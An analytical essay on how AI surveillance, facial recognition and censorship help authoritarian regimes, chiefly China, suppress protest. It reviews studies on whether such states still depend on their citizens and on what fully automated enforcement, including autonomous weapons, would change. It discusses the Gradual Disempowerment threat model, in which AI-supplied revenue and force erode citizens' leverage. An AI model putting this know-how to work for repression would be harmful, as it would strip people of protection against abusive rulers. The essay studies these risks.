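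Engineers may be harder to discipline than owners. Beraja and colleagues found that police departments hired fewer officers in the year after they bought AI, and that a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. If a few thousand technicians eventually replaced a few million police, the technicians could organize more easily, since by Olson's own logic small groups do. They would resemble Egypt's Mamluks, whose masters depended on them for protection. A regime would escape this dependence only if AI systems also maintained the data centers, power plants and chip factories.

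Procurement records could show which side is right. If suppliers are gaining leverage, the prices they charge and the legal favors they receive should rise with the years since the first contract, and rise less in cities that recently changed supplier.

### Facial recognition and protest

Surveillance can help a regime by stopping protests or by helping the ruler learn what people think. The evidence is better for its effect on protests. Beraja and colleagues compared police purchases of facial recognition with local unrest. The data are early, covering 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and contracts from 2013 to 2019, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT Study Reveals How AI Helps China's Authoritarian Regime Stay in Control*.

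Police buy more facial recognition technology after unrest, so a simple comparison could make it look as if the technology caused protests. Beraja and colleagues avoided this problem by using weather conditions that make a local protest more likely when people are already protesting elsewhere in China. They compared how strongly such weather raised unrest in places where the police owned more AI and in places where they owned less.

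A one-standard-deviation increase in police AI cut the effect of the weather on unrest by a quarter. The standard error is large, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about half. When police had also bought cameras, the same increase in the combined stock of AI and cameras cut the effect by half. AI bought by other government agencies made no difference, which is evidence against the idea that well-run cities simply have both more AI and less unrest. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's stability.

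Later work supports the same conclusion. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, compares 136,330 protests with the locations of cameras that software found in 8.2 million street images. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. Cameras alone discouraged protests only within about 200 meters and may have moved some of them slightly farther away. The paper attributes the difference between cities to police using facial recognition to find organizers before a protest grows. That is plausible, although the result for cities is a correlation.

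### Whether the ruler learns the truth

Dictators do not know how much each citizen dislikes them, so they waste rewards on loyal people and punish the wrong people. Xu (2020) argues that digital surveillance changes the balance between repression and buying people off. Yang, in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, replies that frightened people change what they say, which leaves less useful information for training the AI. In an experiment with data on Chinese censorship, he found that AI censors became less accurate where there had been more censorship and repression, according to the abstract quoted in *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023).

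The problem is probably worst in a crisis, when people say things the system has never seen. In 2022, protesters against China's COVID-19 lockdowns held up blank sheets of paper, which contained no words to censor. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) adds that posts from foreign platforms are only partly useful as training data, because people in China use different slang and coded language. Human censors therefore still decide the ambiguous cases. Law is a Hong Kong democracy activist with an interest in the outcome, but the reliance on human reviewers also appears in leaked documents he cites.

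Newer models may need less of this data. A language model trained on the world's text might recognize a blank sheet as a protest without having seen thousands of examples. But Chinese models are themselves censored. In an interview with Truex in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, the political scientist Jennifer Pan says that DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, erased her conversation about visiting the Great Wall when Mao Zedong came up. The police could presumably use an uncensored version, though much of the Chinese text it was trained on would still be censored.

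Anastasopoulos and Lian make a different argument, based on arithmetic. Suppose a million people include ten real plotters, and a system judges each person correctly 99% of the time. It will flag nearly all the plotters and about 10,000 innocent people. They write that "No amount of processing power can change this arithmetic." However, more processing power allows a regime to check each person repeatedly. The table shows the results if the regime acts only against people whom every check flags, and the checks err independently.

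| Checks | Plotters flagged | Innocent people flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 9.8 | 100 |
| 3 | 9.7 | 1 |

Human analysts could not investigate 10,000 people for every ten plotters, but AI systems might be able to. Repeating the checks would not remove errors that they all share, however, such as misreading the same harmless phrase. Real plotters also learn which signals to avoid.

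Machines seem better at watching the regime's own staff. Chinese cities employ grid workers, who monitor households and settle disputes, and some cities now track the workers' phones and require live photos to prove they are on patrol. The sociologist Han Zhang and his team studied 51,611 government contracts and found that cities which adopted such monitoring had fewer protests, according to the Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026). Tracking like this would have helped a Soviet planner, who had no easy way to check what subordinates were doing.

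However, a phone's location shows only that a worker visited a building, not whether he reported honestly on the people inside. Officials can also falsify digital records. During a banking scandal in Henan province in 2022, local officials reportedly turned depositors' health codes red, as if they were infection risks, to stop them from traveling to protest. *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023), a blog post by political scientist Henry Farrell, argues that errors of this general kind last longer in autocracies because few people can criticize them openly.

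So a ruler may well learn more about what people do while learning little about what they believe. In Kuran's terms, he would see who was protesting but not how close everyone else was to joining. Researchers could settle much of this by comparing a regime's secret predictions of unrest with what happened after a sudden shock. If the predictions were less accurate where repression was harshest, Yang would be right. Regimes rarely publish such records, so researchers may not get them until a regime falls.

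### Whether a regime still needs its people

Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that states serve their citizens mainly because they depend on them to pay taxes, work in the economy and staff the army. Rulers who needed educated workers built schools, and in South Korea and Taiwan this investment helped bring about democracy within two generations. Soldiers and police can refuse orders, and a government that mistreats the families they come from risks a coup. If AI systems supplied the tax revenue and the armed force, a government could ignore its citizens at far less risk. This could happen without anyone plotting to seize power.

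Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to a rentier state, which lives on oil or similar income instead of taxes. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI use, makes the same comparison but wrongly says that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Both governments have spent heavily on their citizens. Even a state that doesn't need its people's taxes may want to buy their acquiescence, and it has to keep its soldiers content. AI-run enforcement would also remove the need to keep soldiers content, so it may change more than the comparison with oil states suggests.

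Events in Iran show how much a regime can depend on armed men who are willing to shoot. After the protests of 2022, the regime installed AI-driven cameras to catch women who broke the dress code, but many kept defying it. The cameras also did not prevent an uprising in January 2026, when crowds filled the streets in all 31 provinces. Anastasopoulos and Lian attribute the regime's survival to live ammunition and foreign Shia militias, in a crackdown that may have killed more than 30,000 people. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in an essay quoted by Truex that humans "often have limits in how inhumane they are willing to be." A regime with autonomous weapons would not have to find people willing to shoot protesters or bring them in from abroad.

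One argument that belief would still matter is that coercion works less well on people who are used to it. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, studied two Chinese surveillance projects that happened to coincide with national surveys. Compliance rose sharply when the surveillance was new, then faded, and adding more surveillance did not restore it. They attribute this to people getting used to the cameras and revising their estimate of the risk of disobeying. Few other findings show a tool of control weakening with time. But if people relax because most violations go unpunished, compliance would not fade in the same way under a system that punished every violation.

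Controlling reluctant subjects is also expensive. Law cites an estimate that China spent 1,332 billion yuan on domestic security in 2019, more than its official military budget of 1,190 billion. He says it is unclear whether AI has significantly reduced the cost. A regime can spend less on watching people who accept its right to rule. That saving would matter to a country with strong rivals, but hardly at all to one that dominated the world.

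Belief also matters more during the transition than after it, because soldiers and engineers can object to being replaced as long as some of them are still needed. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios including Kulveit and colleagues', points out that these scenarios all assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose their influence. A revolt or an economic breakdown in the meantime could interrupt that progress.

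Even in a fully automated regime, human rulers would need to share some beliefs. Members of a ruling group have to accept, for example, that five votes out of nine settle a question, and no machine can make them accept this. Below the rulers, Kulveit and colleagues' argument seems stronger to the extent that their premise holds, because a population that cannot strike, withhold taxes or win over soldiers has very little left to threaten the regime with. An early sign that they are right would be governments cutting education and welfare spending, or restricting voting, as AI supplied more of their revenue. The decisive evidence would be machines alone putting down a mass uprising after the human police refused to act.

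### From partly to fully automated states

People still do much of the enforcing in all these cases. *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (China Media Project, 2026) describes proposals by Chinese researchers for systems that would listen and watch for what officials call "potential mass incidents." These systems would warn the police in advance, but the police would still have to respond.

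Failures caused by human enforcers are weak evidence about a state without them, which would have no overworked analysts, idle grid workers or policemen who refuse to shoot. Yang's data problem is more likely to persist, because it comes from the people under surveillance rather than the enforcers. Suppliers would keep their leverage until AI systems could produce and repair everything they ran on.

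Researchers have also measured protests, compliance and censorship over a few years, but not whether regimes survive. A regime can suppress many local protests and still fall in a succession fight. It would help to compare cities as they automate more of their enforcement, for instance by letting software issue fines or block travel without a human decision, to see whether the early gains in compliance last longer in cities with more automation.
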